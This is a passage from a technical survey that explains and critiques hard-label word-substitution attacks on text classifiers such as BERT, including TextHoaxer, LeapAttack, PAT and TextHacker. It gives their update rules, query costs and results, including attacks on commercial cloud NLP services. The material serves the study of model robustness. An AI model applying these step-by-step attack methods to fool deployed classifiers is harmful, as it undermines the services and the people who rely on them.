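The attacker shortens the old shift p by 6% and adds a small part of the random step u, because that step raised the similarity. If the similarity had fallen to 0.55, the attacker would have subtracted part of the step instead, giving 0.94p − 0.03u.

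If the random row for "laughable" is (−0.5, 1.0), the shift goes from (0.8, 0.4) to (0.74, 0.40). The closest word is still "laughable", so this update doesn't change the text. The paper describes no step that resets P to the exact vector of the chosen word, so small movements can add up. In this example, the 6% reduction alone would turn "laughable" into "comical" after six updates and into "funny" after 24. The attacker returns the most similar adversarial text found during the search, so a later move in the wrong direction can't make the result worse.

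Ye and colleagues modelled the gradient estimate on that of Cheng and colleagues, who minimised the distance from an image to the decision boundary. Each measurement of that distance requires a search with many queries. TextHoaxer instead measures similarity, which the attacker can compute locally, and uses its queries to make v′ adversarial.

The estimate is rough, however, because a single change in similarity is used to update every entry in the matrix. With vectors of 300 numbers, a common size, the matrix for a 20-word review has 6,000 entries. If similarity rose because "flick" became "movie", the update also moves the row for "laughable" along its own random numbers, which had nothing to do with the improvement. Cheng and colleagues found the estimate from one random direction "very noisy" and averaged the estimates from 20, whereas TextHoaxer uses one direction per update.

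TextHoaxer also takes much larger random steps. Its β is 0.5, compared with 0.005 in Cheng and colleagues' image attack, although the two values apply to different spaces. A very small step would usually leave every shifted vector closest to the same word as before, so the similarity would not change and the estimated gradient would be zero.

The number of queries per estimate depends on how many words the attacker must replace before the class changes. If v′ needs ten replacements, the estimate takes ten queries, so a budget of 1,000 allows at most 100 estimates, not counting queries to check the updated text. Later the same year, *LeapAttack* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) criticised the reliance on random directions and used directions towards real synonyms instead.

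### Updating the magnitude

With the directions fixed, the attacker changes each magnitude γᵢ by a gradient step of size η₂ = 0.05:

γᵢ ← γᵢ − η₂[λ₁ × (slope of −Sim) + θ(λ₃, γᵢ)]

Ye and colleagues estimate the slope by removing word i from the adversarial text, but they give no formula for turning the result into a number.

The function θ is meant to represent the L1 penalty. As printed, it is

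- γᵢ − λ₃ if γᵢ is at least λ₃;
- 0 if γᵢ lies between −λ₃ and λ₃;
- γᵢ + λ₃ if γᵢ is at most −λ₃.

This function, the *soft threshold*, is standard in sparse optimisation, but its place in the printed update is unusual. Goldstein, Studer and Baraniuk (2014), in *A Field Guide to Forward-Backward Splitting with a FASTA Implementation*, set out the usual procedure for a loss with an L1 penalty. First take an ordinary gradient step on the smooth part of the loss, here the similarity term. Then apply the soft threshold to the result, with the step size times the penalty weight as the threshold:

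γᵢ ← θ(η₂λ₃, γᵢ − η₂ × slope)

A soft-threshold step uses its output as the new magnitude. TextHoaxer's printed update instead uses that output as a gradient and subtracts a fraction of it from the old magnitude. The table compares one step of each with the paper's settings, leaving out the similarity term so that only the penalty acts.

| Magnitude before | After the step as printed | After the usual sparse step |
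|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.290 | 0.295 |
| 0.150 | 0.1475 | 0.145 |
| 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.075 |
| 0.004 | 0.004 | 0 |

The usual L1 step subtracts 0.005 each time until the magnitude reaches exactly zero, which takes 60 steps from the paper's starting value of 0.3. The printed step shrinks large magnitudes faster, but it weakens as they approach 0.1 and has no effect below that. After 60 steps, the magnitude would still be about 0.109. In effect, the printed formula penalises the square of the amount by which a magnitude exceeds 0.1, so it leaves in place the small values that an L1 penalty is useful for removing.

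The adversarial text can still end up with few changes. The similarity term may push a magnitude below 0.1, and the conversion to words restores an original word as soon as it is the closest permitted one, even if the shift isn't zero. In the example with "funny", the penalty alone would not restore the original word. Reducing the magnitude from 0.3 to 0.1 would cut the shift to a third of its length, and the closest word would then be "comical".

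Two other details of the printed method are puzzling. The squared-length term also depends on the magnitudes, since ‖pᵢ‖² = γᵢ²‖ρᵢ‖², but the gradient for γᵢ has no λ₂ term. This matters less because the direction update already shortens every shift. Ye and colleagues also start every magnitude at 0.3, regardless of the shift's length. If this includes words that have not been replaced, the L1 term starts at 0.3n however many substitutions the text contains.

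Ye and colleagues released their code, which may handle these points differently. They did not test the attack with any of the three terms removed, so their results don't show how much the sparsity penalty contributes.

### The test with 1,000 queries

Ye and colleagues tested TextHoaxer on the seven datasets described earlier, counting MNLI's second test set as an eighth. They attacked BERT, WordCNN and WordLSTM on the sentiment and topic datasets, and only BERT on entailment. They compared it with HLBB and with the soft-label attacks TextFooler, PWWS, TextBugger and DeepWordBug. The soft-label attacks normally rank words by their effect on the confidence score, but here they received only the predicted class.

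Since every attack began with the same random start, the table of results against BERT has a single after-attack accuracy for each dataset.

| Dataset | After-attack accuracy, every attack | Similarity (HLBB / TextHoaxer) | Perturbation rate (HLBB / TextHoaxer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 1.0% | 0.625 / 0.673 | 14.5% / 11.9% |
| AG News | 2.8% | 0.605 / 0.632 | 17.8% / 15.8% |
| Yahoo Answers | 0.5% | 0.687 / 0.702 | 7.5% / 6.8% |
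| Yelp | 5.2% | 0.719 / 0.738 | 10.4% / 9.6% |
| IMDB | 0.1% | 0.832 / 0.847 | 5.6% / 5.2% |
| SNLI | 1.3% | 0.359 / 0.387 | 18.5% / 16.6% |
| MNLI | 2.9% | 0.496 / 0.529 | 14.5% / 12.7% |
| MNLI, other genres | 1.7% | 0.507 / 0.544 | 14.3% / 12.5% |

TextHoaxer had the highest similarity and the lowest perturbation rate in all 18 combinations of dataset and victim model, but the differences are small. At the average text lengths, the differences in perturbation rate come to about half a word per review on MR, 0.8 of a word per review on IMDB and one word per seven hypotheses on SNLI. Ye and colleagues report a single figure for each combination and don't report how much it would vary between random starts. Human raters ranked the two attacks equally for closeness in meaning.

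TextHoaxer changes only one word in some of its best examples. Replacing "intense" with "ponderous" in a review that begins "An intense and effective film about loneliness" changed WordLSTM's prediction from positive to negative.

HLBB was not always TextHoaxer's closest competitor. Against WordCNN on IMDB, HLBB's texts had the lowest similarity of the six attacks (0.892) and the highest perturbation rate (4.53%). TextBugger, run without the confidence scores it normally uses, reached 0.897 and 4.35%, and TextHoaxer reached 0.901 and 4.27%. HLBB's genetic search apparently achieves very little on long texts within 1,000 queries, so a modest improvement was enough to beat it.

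With many more queries and no budget, HLBB stays much closer to the original text on long reviews than TextHoaxer does. It changed 3.1% of the words on IMDB and 6.7% on Yelp, compared with TextHoaxer's 5.2% and 9.6%. On SNLI the two perturbation rates are almost equal, though HLBB's texts had the higher similarity, 0.45 compared with 0.387. Both groups attacked the same 1,000 texts per dataset, but small differences between their results mean little because Maheshwary and colleagues discarded adversarial texts with more than a quarter of the words changed, and Ye and colleagues mention no such limit.

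Ye and colleagues also tested budgets of 100, 400, 700 and 1,000 queries against WordLSTM on IMDB. TextHoaxer's average similarity rose with the budget, and it beat HLBB on both measures at all four sizes. They do not say whether the budget includes initialisation queries. This makes little difference at 1,000 queries but a large one at 100, since initialisation takes about 43 queries on an average IMDB review.

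### What the shared start makes fair

Every attack starts from the same adversarial texts, so each method's average similarity and perturbation rate cover the same texts. An attack therefore can't improve its averages by failing on hard texts or by starting from better adversarial ones. Differences in the averages should come from what each method did after initialisation.

The same design rules out any comparison of success rates. The 1.0% accuracy on MR shows how often random synonyms fool BERT, and TextHoaxer's own updates do not affect it. If initialisation fails on a text, TextHoaxer has nothing to improve. *LimeAttack* (2023) criticises earlier hard-label attacks in general on this point, arguing that initialisation limits both their success rate and the quality of their texts.

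The shared starting texts also seem to account for much of the measured quality. TextFooler has no restoration stage, and without scores it has little basis for choosing between synonyms. Yet its perturbation rate in this test was only 5.8% on IMDB and 20.0% on SNLI. These rates are close to the 6.0% and 21.0% that Maheshwary and colleagues found after restoration alone, and far below those straight after initialisation. Most likely, Ye and colleagues had already applied restoration to the shared texts, although their paper mentions only random initialisation. If so, TextHoaxer's updates removed fewer than two further substitutions from an average IMDB review.

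The figures also don't show how TextHoaxer compares with soft-label attacks used as designed, because those attacks were run without the classifier's scores and without their own way of finding a first adversarial text. Guo and colleagues later kept the shared initialisation for hard-label attacks but gave TextFooler and TextBugger access to the scores.

TextHoaxer succeeded much less often when another group ran it. Yu and colleagues gave it 500 queries per text against BERT on the three entailment test sets and measured success rates of 61.0%, 64.0% and 63.8%. Ye and colleagues reported an after-attack accuracy of 1.3% on SNLI, which corresponds to a success rate of about 98.5%. The likely reason for the lower rates is Yu and colleagues' limit of four synonyms per word rather than their query budget, as with HLBB's low success rates in the same paper.

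The perturbation rates in their test were between 12.0% and 14.1%, lower than Ye and colleagues' figures. The averages leave out more than a third of the texts, probably those that needed the most changes, so the lower rates don't necessarily mean that TextHoaxer worked better. TextHoaxer succeeded more often than HLBB on all three test sets, so the two attacks must have had different starting texts, different definitions of success, or both in this comparison.

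## LeapAttack: estimating a direction from real synonyms

TextHoaxer's gradient estimate starts from a random vector, which the attacker rounds to the closest permitted word before querying the victim model. Later in 2022, Ye and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on TextHoaxer, argued that such vectors round to only some of a word's synonyms. For instance, a synonym whose vector lies among several others is the closest word to few random points, so the attacker may never try it. In LeapAttack, which they presented at the data-mining conference KDD, the attacker instead samples real synonyms and computes directions from them.

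LeapAttack keeps a single adversarial text, as TextHoaxer does, instead of a population like HLBB's. This saves queries, and Ye and colleagues also mention that a bad substitution in one candidate in a population can pass to its descendants.

### One iteration

The attack begins with random initialisation and then runs for up to 100 iterations of five steps:

1. Restore original words, as in HLBB, until one more restoration would return the text to its correct class.
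2. At each position that is still changed, draw k = 5 synonyms from the synonym set. Put each one into the text, leaving the other words alone, and query the victim model. Score the synonym +1 if the text stays misclassified and −1 if it does not.
3. Combine the scores and the word vectors into an estimated gradient g for that position.
4. Choose the synonym whose direction from the current word has the highest cosine with g.
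5. Go back to the original text and insert the chosen words one at a time, stopping as soon as the victim model returns a wrong class.

At the end, the attacker returns the most similar adversarial text found in any iteration. The paper does not specify the order of insertion in step 5 or what happens if the text is still classified correctly after the last insertion.

With p changed words, restoration takes up to 2p queries, the samples take 5p and the insertions take up to p. The total is at most 8p, or 16 queries for a short review with two changed words and 48 for a long one with six. In HLBB, a single mutation of one word can take 51. Sampling still uses most of the queries, and according to Guo and colleagues, the later HQA-Attack tried to address the large number of queries that gradient estimation needs.

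### The gradient estimate

Let d_l be the vector from the current word to the l-th sampled synonym, μ_l that synonym's score, and μ̄ the average of the k scores. The estimate is

g = (1 / (k − 1)) × Σ (μ_l − μ̄) d_l

Take three samples and vectors of two numbers. The average score in this example is (1 − 1 + 1) / 3 = 1/3.

| Synonym | d | Score μ | μ − μ̄ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | +1 | 2/3 | (2/3, 0) |
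| B | (0, 1) | −1 | −4/3 | (0, −4/3) |
| C | (−1, 0) | +1 | 2/3 | (−2/3, 0) |

The contributions add to (0, −4/3), and dividing by k − 1 = 2 gives g = (0, −2/3). A and C lie in opposite directions and both kept the text misclassified, so their contributions cancel. Only B returned the text to its correct class, and g points directly away from B.

The attacker now compares g with every synonym in the set, including those not sampled. Suppose there are two unsampled synonyms, D at (0.3, −0.4) and E at (0.6, 0.3). The cosines with g are 0 for A and C, −1 for B, 0.8 for D and −0.45 for E. The attacker chooses D without having tried it at this position. Cosine ignores length, so a much more distant word at (3, −4) would have tied with D.

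If all the samples return the same result, every μ_l equals μ̄, all the weights are zero, and g is the zero vector. The attacker has then used five queries on the word and leaves it unchanged. This happens often when the text is far from the decision boundary. If 90% of a word's synonyms would keep the text misclassified, five random samples all agree about 59% of the time. If half of them would, all five agree about 6% of the time. Restoration leaves the text only just misclassified, which makes mixed results more likely.

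The formula also has a simpler form. If a of the samples keep the text misclassified and b return it to the correct class, then

g = 2ab / (k(k − 1)) × (average vector of the a words − average vector of the b words).

The current word's vector cancels out in the subtraction, so LeapAttack's direction points from the average vector of the synonyms that fail to the average vector of the synonyms that work.

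### Away from the boundary and back

The attacker estimates the gradient of Q = (score of the wrong class) − (score of the correct class), but can observe only whether Q is positive. Following the estimated gradient g should increase Q, which pushes the text away from the decision boundary and further into the wrong class. g does not measure how close the text is to the original.

The push can still help because it can let the attacker restore more of the original words. In the film review from the HLBB section, HLBB gets stuck with two changed words because its mutation rejects "ridiculous" as a replacement for "laughable". LeapAttack's rule can accept "ridiculous", and the attacker can then drop "flick", either because the insertions in step 5 stop early or because the next restoration removes it.

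LeapAttack therefore relies on restoring original words, stopping the insertions early, and keeping the most similar text found to stay close to the original. This works less well when only one changed word remains, because restoration can't remove it and g favours synonyms that make the misclassification more secure, which are not necessarily the closest in meaning.

### Whether the estimator suits a finite set of words

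LeapAttack's formula comes from HopSkipJumpAttack, an image attack that averages small displacements according to the class the classifier returns for each. It draws the displacements evenly from all directions around an image on the boundary, so movements that don't affect the class tend to cancel out. The boundary is also nearly flat over very short distances. Synonyms, however, are not evenly spread around the current word and can't be arbitrarily close to it.

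If a word's synonyms are unevenly spread, the estimate can point in the wrong direction. Suppose the class depends only on the first coordinate, so the true gradient points along (1, 0). The word has just two synonyms, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and only the first keeps the text misclassified. The formula gives g = (2, 2), which is 45 degrees off, and trying the same two synonyms again would not correct it.

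Ye and colleagues write that dividing by k − 1 makes the estimator unbiased. The estimator g is the sample covariance between the scores and the displacements, and k − 1 is the usual divisor for an unbiased covariance. But the covariance over a word's synonyms need not point along the classifier's gradient. It is also unclear what that gradient would be, since the victim model accepts only words and Q therefore has no value at a point between two synonyms in the attacker's counter-fitted embedding space.

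The derivation from images is therefore weak support for the method, but the method can work without it. In the example with two synonyms, the direction (2, 2) is the wrong gradient but still picks the right word. A line between two averages is a simple way to separate two groups, and it is useful if the synonyms that keep the text misclassified tend to lie on the same side of the embedding space, which has to be tested experimentally.

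Ye and colleagues tested LeapAttack on WordCNN with parts of the method removed. In one version, the attacker restored words as usual but then chose a random synonym for each changed position. In another, the attacker estimated the gradient without first restoring words. Each cell gives the semantic similarity followed by the perturbation rate.

| Dataset | Restoration, random synonym | Gradient, no restoration | Both |
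|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 0.622, 13.0% | 0.635, 12.9% | 0.686, 10.7% |
| AG News | 0.705, 13.3% | 0.699, 15.5% | 0.789, 9.0% |
| Yahoo Answers | 0.719, 8.4% | 0.684, 10.9% | 0.782, 5.6% |
| Yelp | 0.783, 9.0% | 0.594, 18.3% | 0.862, 5.8% |
| IMDB | 0.891, 4.5% | 0.691, 13.6% | 0.929, 2.9% |

The gradient clearly beats a random choice on all five datasets. But the attacker also learns from the five sample queries which of those words keep the text misclassified, and a random choice from the whole synonym set doesn't use that information. Ye and colleagues did not test picking one of the successful samples, so the results don't separate the benefit of the direction from the benefit of having tried five words.

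The losses without restoration are largest on the long reviews of Yelp and IMDB. Ye and colleagues attribute them to gradients that are inaccurate away from the boundary, but part of the loss must come simply from skipping the step that puts original words back.

### Results on eight datasets

The test followed TextHoaxer's design, including the shared random start, but each attack ran until it converged instead of stopping at a fixed query budget. The table shows similarity and perturbation rate for attacks on BERT.

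| Dataset | HLBB | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 0.648, 13.4% | 0.673, 11.8% | 0.680, 10.4% |
| AG News | 0.689, 12.8% | 0.638, 15.7% | 0.699, 10.9% |
| Yahoo Answers | 0.716, 5.9% | 0.709, 6.7% | 0.720, 4.9% |
| Yelp | 0.784, 7.1% | 0.746, 9.3% | 0.805, 6.0% |
| IMDB | 0.875, 3.3% | 0.853, 4.9% | 0.893, 2.9% |
| SNLI | 0.366, 18.2% | 0.389, 16.4% | 0.362, 15.9% |
| MNLI | 0.503, 14.2% | 0.532, 12.6% | 0.515, 11.9% |
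| MNLI, other genres | 0.518, 13.8% | 0.547, 12.4% | 0.532, 11.3% |

On the five sentiment and topic datasets, LeapAttack had the highest similarity and the lowest perturbation rate against all three victim models. Its lead over the next best attack was modest. Against BERT, it changed about 1.7 fewer words in an average Yelp review, 0.9 fewer in an IMDB review and 0.3 fewer in an MR review. Against WordCNN on MR, its similarity was only 0.002 above TextHoaxer's. The paper gives no measure of how much these figures vary between runs.

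On entailment, LeapAttack changed the fewest words, but TextHoaxer's texts had higher similarity to the originals on all three test sets, as did HLBB's on SNLI. A perturbation rate of 15.9% on an eight-word hypothesis is about 1.3 words, so restoration can undo almost no further changes, and the similarity score depends on which synonym fills the remaining position. TextHoaxer and HLBB choose replacements by their similarity to the original text, while LeapAttack chooses by the direction away from the boundary. This difference probably explains the result, though Ye and colleagues do not discuss it beyond calling LeapAttack's similarity "comparatively high".

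Some of the example substitutions in the LeapAttack paper are odd. Replacing "day" with the French word "jours" changed the label of a news item about a school sports match from "sports" to "world", and replacing "delicious" with "loverly" changed the label of a restaurant review to negative.

Without the 1,000-query limit, HLBB beat TextHoaxer on four of the five sentiment and topic datasets, so the limit largely explains HLBB's poor results on long texts in the earlier comparison.

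### Queries and the number of samples

Ye and colleagues report how many queries each attack needed to converge against BERT, without saying how they decided that an attack had converged.

| Dataset | HLBB | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 1,905 | 800 | 750 |
| AG News | 7,137 | 1,400 | 2,572 |
| Yahoo Answers | 6,263 | 1,500 | 1,812 |
| Yelp | 10,431 | 1,381 | 2,908 |
| IMDB | 10,004 | 1,416 | 2,795 |

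LeapAttack needed between 28% and 39% of HLBB's queries. TextHoaxer stopped improving sooner than LeapAttack on every dataset except MR, but usually produced worse texts. When Ye and colleagues stopped LeapAttack at the number of queries TextHoaxer had needed, LeapAttack had higher similarity on AG News (0.688 against 0.638), Yelp (0.771 against 0.746) and IMDB (0.867 against 0.853). On Yahoo Answers, LeapAttack had changed fewer words after 1,500 queries (5.8% against 6.7%) but had lower similarity (0.704 against 0.709), and it needed 312 more queries to overtake TextHoaxer.

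These query counts are still large for an attacker who pays for access or works within a quota. According to Ye and colleagues, Microsoft's text-analysis service allowed 5,000 free requests a month, enough to attack one IMDB review at 2,795 queries per review. The 750 queries on MR are at least five times the budgets that Guo and colleagues later set for reviews of that length.

The number of samples made little difference in attacks on WordLSTM. Ye and colleagues tried k = 3, 5, 7 and 10, and similarity varied by no more than 0.008 on any dataset. They take this as a sign that the gradient estimate is stable. The result is a little surprising, because averaging over more samples should reduce the estimate's random error. Three samples gave the lowest perturbation rate on four of the five datasets, and on AG News the rate rose steadily from 11.0% with three samples to 11.6% with ten.

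Random error may not be the main problem. More samples can't correct an error that comes from the arrangement of the synonyms, and a rough direction may be good enough when it only has to pick one of 50 words. In either case, three samples seem a better choice than the paper's default of five, since by the count above they would reduce an iteration from 8p queries to 6p.

### PAT and later variants

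A year later, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PAT*, criticised LeapAttack on two grounds. They wrote that gradient-based attacks assume changes in embedding space follow a Gaussian distribution, as in image attacks, although words occupy only scattered points. They also wrote that turning a continuous gradient back into a word causes unavoidable errors. The first objection fits TextHoaxer better, because TextHoaxer draws random vectors from a normal distribution, while LeapAttack samples real words. It applies to LeapAttack only because LeapAttack's formula comes from attacks that sample evenly.

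PAT uses the same loop of restoration and replacement, and tries five synonyms at each changed position. It averages the vectors of the synonyms that kept the text misclassified, and separately averages those of the synonyms that did not. PAT calls the two averages *prototypes*. If all five synonyms give the same result, there is only one group, and PAT keeps the word.

The line between the prototypes has the same direction as LeapAttack's g, as the second form of the formula shows. The difference is in how the attacker uses it. PAT treats the midpoint between the prototypes as an estimate of the decision boundary and looks for the word just beyond it:

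1. Keep only the synonyms that are closer to the prototype of the misclassified group.
2. Measure how far each of them lies from the other prototype along the line between the two.
3. Choose the synonym with the smallest distance that still makes the text adversarial.

In the example with synonyms A to E, the prototype of the misclassified group is the average of A and C, which is (0, 0). The other prototype is B, at (0, 1), so the estimated boundary crosses the line at a height of 0.5. A, C, D and E are on the misclassified side. Their distances from B along the line are 1 for A and C, 1.4 for D and 0.7 for E. PAT first tries E, the word closest to the boundary, whereas LeapAttack chose D, the word that points most directly away from the boundary.

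PAT's rule assumes that a word near the boundary has changed the meaning less. This is plausible because an original word that restoration could not put back normally lies on the other side. But the rule measures distance along only one direction in the embedding space and does not use the original word's vector, so a synonym just past the boundary can still be far from the original word in other directions.

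In the published comparison, PAT had higher similarity and a lower perturbation rate than LeapAttack on all five sentiment and topic datasets, against all three victim models. The table shows the results against BERT and the number of queries each attack needed to converge.

| Dataset | LeapAttack | PAT | Queries (LeapAttack / PAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 0.680, 10.4% | 0.690, 10.4% | 750 / 750 |
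| AG News | 0.699, 10.9% | 0.724, 9.7% | 2,572 / 2,607 |
| Yahoo Answers | 0.720, 4.9% | 0.743, 4.4% | 1,812 / 1,932 |
| Yelp | 0.805, 6.0% | 0.829, 5.2% | 2,908 / 3,360 |
| IMDB | 0.893, 2.9% | 0.907, 2.3% | 2,795 / 3,354 |

PAT took longer to converge on four of the datasets, by up to 20% on IMDB, but Ye and colleagues report that it also generally performed better at equal numbers of queries. They did not test it on entailment, where a rule that favours milder replacements might have helped most.

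Without restoration, LeapAttack's similarity against WordCNN on AG News fell from 0.789 to 0.699, while PAT's fell only from 0.816 to 0.810, although PAT's perturbation rate rose from 7.9% to 11.6%. PAT's replacements apparently preserve similarity by themselves, whereas LeapAttack relies on restoration to recover it. A version of PAT that simply took the synonym closest to the original word reached a similarity of only 0.688, lower than the 0.709 it reached with random synonyms, presumably because the closest synonym returns the text to its correct class too often.

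PAT also queries its chosen word before accepting it, a check that LeapAttack does not make for individual words. Ye and colleagues did not test LeapAttack's rule in PAT's loop, so part of the improvement may come from that check.

PAT's pseudocode suggests another reason why random initialisation succeeds more often in this group's papers than in HLBB's. The attacker can replace every word, whereas HLBB stops at 30% of the positions. In the LeapAttack tests on WordCNN, the starting texts had between 31% and 44% of their words changed.

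Ye and colleagues also ran PAT on three commercial services, using 100 MR reviews for each. Accuracy fell from 74% to 0% on Google Cloud's service, from 69% to 1% on Amazon Comprehend and from 71% to 6% on Microsoft Azure's, with 10% to 11% of the words changed. Google's service changed its label for one review from positive to negative when "forceful" replaced "intense".

More recent attacks still use gradients but change other parts of the method. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, describe *Hard label adversarial attack with high query efficiency against NLP models* (2025) as "dual-gradient fusion", which combines two gradients to try to reduce the number of queries. *Efficient hard-label adversarial attacks against natural language processing models* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds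 an attention mechanism to the initialisation stage, which is random in LeapAttack and PAT. To improve the resulting text, the attack also clusters synonyms by meaning and uses a "semantic gradient" to widen the search for replacements as it proceeds.

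## TextHacker: local search that learns which words matter

An attacker who sees only the predicted class can't rank words as TextFooler does, by changing them in the correctly classified text. Yu and colleagues observed that such changes are much more informative in a text that is already misclassified. Replacing a word there often restores the correct class, which shows that the word matters. Their attack, TextHacker, published in December 2022, records the results of these replacements and uses them to choose the next changes.

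In the TextHacker presentation slides, the original text is "I like the film a lot" (positive) and the adversarial text is "I love the movie a lot" (negative). Changing "like" to "love" is necessary because the text becomes positive again when "like" is put back, but changing "film" to "movie" is unnecessary because the text stays negative when "film" is put back.

HLBB and TextHoaxer make similar queries but use each answer only to accept or reject a candidate. An earlier attack used reinforcement learning to learn word importance, and Yu and colleagues note that it did well with confidence scores but poorly with labels alone. They suspect that it learned little from labels because the label seldom changes while the attack is turning a correctly classified text into an adversarial one.

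### The random start and the weight table

Each word's candidate set contains the word itself and its four nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted embeddings. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning-based Hybrid Local Search for the Hard-label Textual Attack* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), named GloVe as the source of the synonyms, which would include more antonyms. The results in the two versions are almost identical, so perhaps only the description changed.

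To find a first adversarial text, TextHacker replaces every word with a random member of its candidate set and queries the victim model, repeating this until the predicted class changes or the query budget runs out. HLBB stops after one pass over 30% of the positions, so TextHacker has many more chances to succeed. But its starting texts are much further from the originals. If all five candidates are equally likely, about 80% of the words with synonyms will change.

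The attacker then sets up a table of weights, all initially zero, with one row per word and one column per candidate. A high weight means that a candidate seems to help keep the text misclassified. The sum of a row, called the *position weight*, estimates how much that position matters.

### One step of local search

Local search looks for a better solution among the close neighbours of the current one. In TextHacker, one step works as follows:

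1. Choose up to five of the changed positions at random, favouring those with low position weights.
2. At each chosen position, either restore the original word or draw a word from the candidate set, favouring high weights. The two options are equally likely.
3. Query the victim model. Keep the new text if it is still misclassified, and otherwise go back to the previous one.
4. Update the weights of the words that went in and came out.

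The probabilities in the first two steps are

P(position i) ∝ 1 − σ(Wᵢ)

P(candidate j at position i) ∝ σ(Wᵢⱼ)

where Wᵢ is the position weight, Wᵢⱼ is the weight of one candidate, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Yu and colleagues use it because the weights can drift far apart, and the search could then get stuck on the same few choices.

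The sigmoid can reduce a position's chance of being chosen by a much larger factor than it can increase it. An untested position has a value of 0.5. A position weight of −5 raises this only to 0.993, so even a position that looks completely unimportant is at most twice as likely to be chosen as an untested one. A weight of 5 lowers the value to 0.007, so the attacker almost never chooses that position.

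The update depends only on the class that the victim model returns:

| Class returned | Word put in | Word taken out | Position weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| still wrong | +0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| correct again | −0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |

These values use the paper's reward of 0.5, while the slides give a reward of 1, which would double them all.

A local search step can't increase the number of changed words, because the attacker only chooses positions that have already changed.

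### Three updates worked through

The table below follows the weights for "I love the movie a lot", with position weights in brackets. The first two queries come from the slides. The third is invented and assumes that "enjoy" is also in the candidate set for "like".

| Text tried | Class | like / love / enjoy | film / movie |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 / 0 / 0 (0) | 0 / 0 (0) |
| I like the movie a lot | positive | −0.5 / 1 / 0 (0.5) | 0 / 0 (0) |
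| I love the film a lot | negative | −0.5 / 1 / 0 (0.5) | 0.5 / −1 (−0.5) |
| I enjoy the film a lot | negative | −0.5 / 0 / 0.5 (0) | 0.5 / −1 (−0.5) |

The first query fails, so "love" stays in the text and its weight rises. If the attacker now chooses one of the two changed positions, the probability of choosing "movie" is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.378) = 57%

compared with 43% for "love". The second query succeeds, and "film" is back for good unless recombination, described below, brings "movie" in again.

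The third query shows a weakness in the rule. The position weight for "like" returns to zero, although the change at that position is now the only reason the text is classified as negative. The rule treats a text that stays misclassified as evidence that the position has little effect, but this query showed only that "enjoy" works as well as "love". Restoring "like" would still have made the text positive.

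A step that changes several words also gives them all the same reward. If the attacker had restored "like" and "film" together, the text would have become positive and both position weights would have risen by 0.5, even though "movie" contributed nothing. Changing several words at once is still useful early on, when the random start may have left dozens or perhaps more than a hundred unnecessary substitutions in a long review. Yu and colleagues found that a smaller limit restricted the search too much, while a larger one raised the perturbation rate.

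### Recombination and the stopping rule

TextHacker combines local search with a small population, which is why Yu and colleagues call it a *hybrid* local search. The first population has four texts: the first adversarial text and the results of three successive local search steps from it. Each generation then has three stages:

1. Create two new texts by recombination. For each, pick two members of the population at random and choose each word from one of them, guided by the weights.
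2. Run eight local search steps on each of the six texts.
3. Keep the four misclassified texts with the lowest perturbation rates.

Each generation uses 6 × 8 = 48 queries, so a budget of 2,000 allows about 41 generations, or fewer depending on how many queries the random start used. The attacker stops when the budget runs out and returns the text with the fewest changed words. The search has no convergence test, so it continues even if only one changed word is left.

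One generation of HLBB can use about 30 times as many queries as one generation of TextHacker, and HLBB carries only its population forward. If a synonym returns a candidate to the correct class, HLBB discards that text and may later query the same synonym in an almost identical candidate. TextHacker also discards the text, but it uses the result to update the weight table, which all members of the population share. The table does not record which other substitutions were present or which texts have already been tried, so TextHacker can still repeat a query.

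HLBB discards poor offspring immediately, whereas TextHacker gives each one eight local search steps before comparing it with the others. Offspring that fall just on the wrong side of the decision boundary may still cross it during those steps, which makes the population less likely to get stuck in a local optimum.

TextHacker never calculates semantic similarity during the search. A text's score is one minus its perturbation rate if the classifier mislabels it and zero otherwise, so replacing a poor synonym with a better one doesn't improve the score. Skipping the similarity calculation makes the attack faster. In the preprint, Yu and colleagues report 50 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 97 for HLBB.

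### Success and perturbation rates

Yu and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 random texts from each test set and averaged the results over five runs. They allowed 2,000 queries per text for attacks on BERT, WordCNN and WordLSTM on the five sentiment and topic datasets, and 500 for attacks on BERT on the three entailment test sets. Every attack could choose from four synonyms per word, and an attack counted as successful only if it changed less than 25% of the words.

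The table gives the success rate followed by the perturbation rate for attacks on BERT. PSO, which reads confidence scores, is included for reference.

| Dataset | PSO | HLBB | TextHoaxer | TextHacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 45.8%, 12.1% | 54.7%, 13.4% | 52.0%, 12.8% | 63.2%, 11.9% |
| IMDB | 60.3%, 3.7% | 77.0%, 4.8% | 78.8%, 5.1% | 81.5%, 3.4% |
| MR | 74.4%, 10.7% | 65.8%, 11.4% | 67.1%, 11.1% | 73.1%, 11.4% |
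| Yelp | 47.9%, 7.5% | 57.1%, 8.2% | 58.3%, 8.5% | 63.2%, 6.7% |
| Yahoo Answers | 64.7%, 6.6% | 82.0%, 7.7% | 83.1%, 7.6% | 87.2%, 6.3% |
| SNLI | 70.7%, 15.0% | 57.2%, 14.0% | 61.0%, 14.1% | 70.3%, 15.0% |
| MNLI | 72.0%, 12.9% | 58.3%, 12.2% | 64.0%, 12.4% | 68.3%, 12.8% |
| MNLI, other genres | 70.8%, 12.4% | 58.6%, 11.8% | 63.8%, 12.0% | 69.0%, 12.4% |

TextHacker had the highest success rate of the hard-label attacks in all 15 classification tests across the three victim models. Its lead over the next best ranged from 1.3 percentage points (WordCNN on IMDB) to 8.5 (BERT on AG News). It also had the lowest perturbation rate except on MR, where TextHoaxer's was slightly lower against each model.

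TextHacker's lower perturbation rates are averaged over more texts, probably including harder ones, which makes them more impressive. On one MR review classified by BERT, TextHacker changed three words, such as "wonderfully" to "marvellously", while HLBB changed eight and TextHoaxer seven. Both of the other attacks replaced "heroine" with "smack", apparently because the word was mistaken for "heroin".

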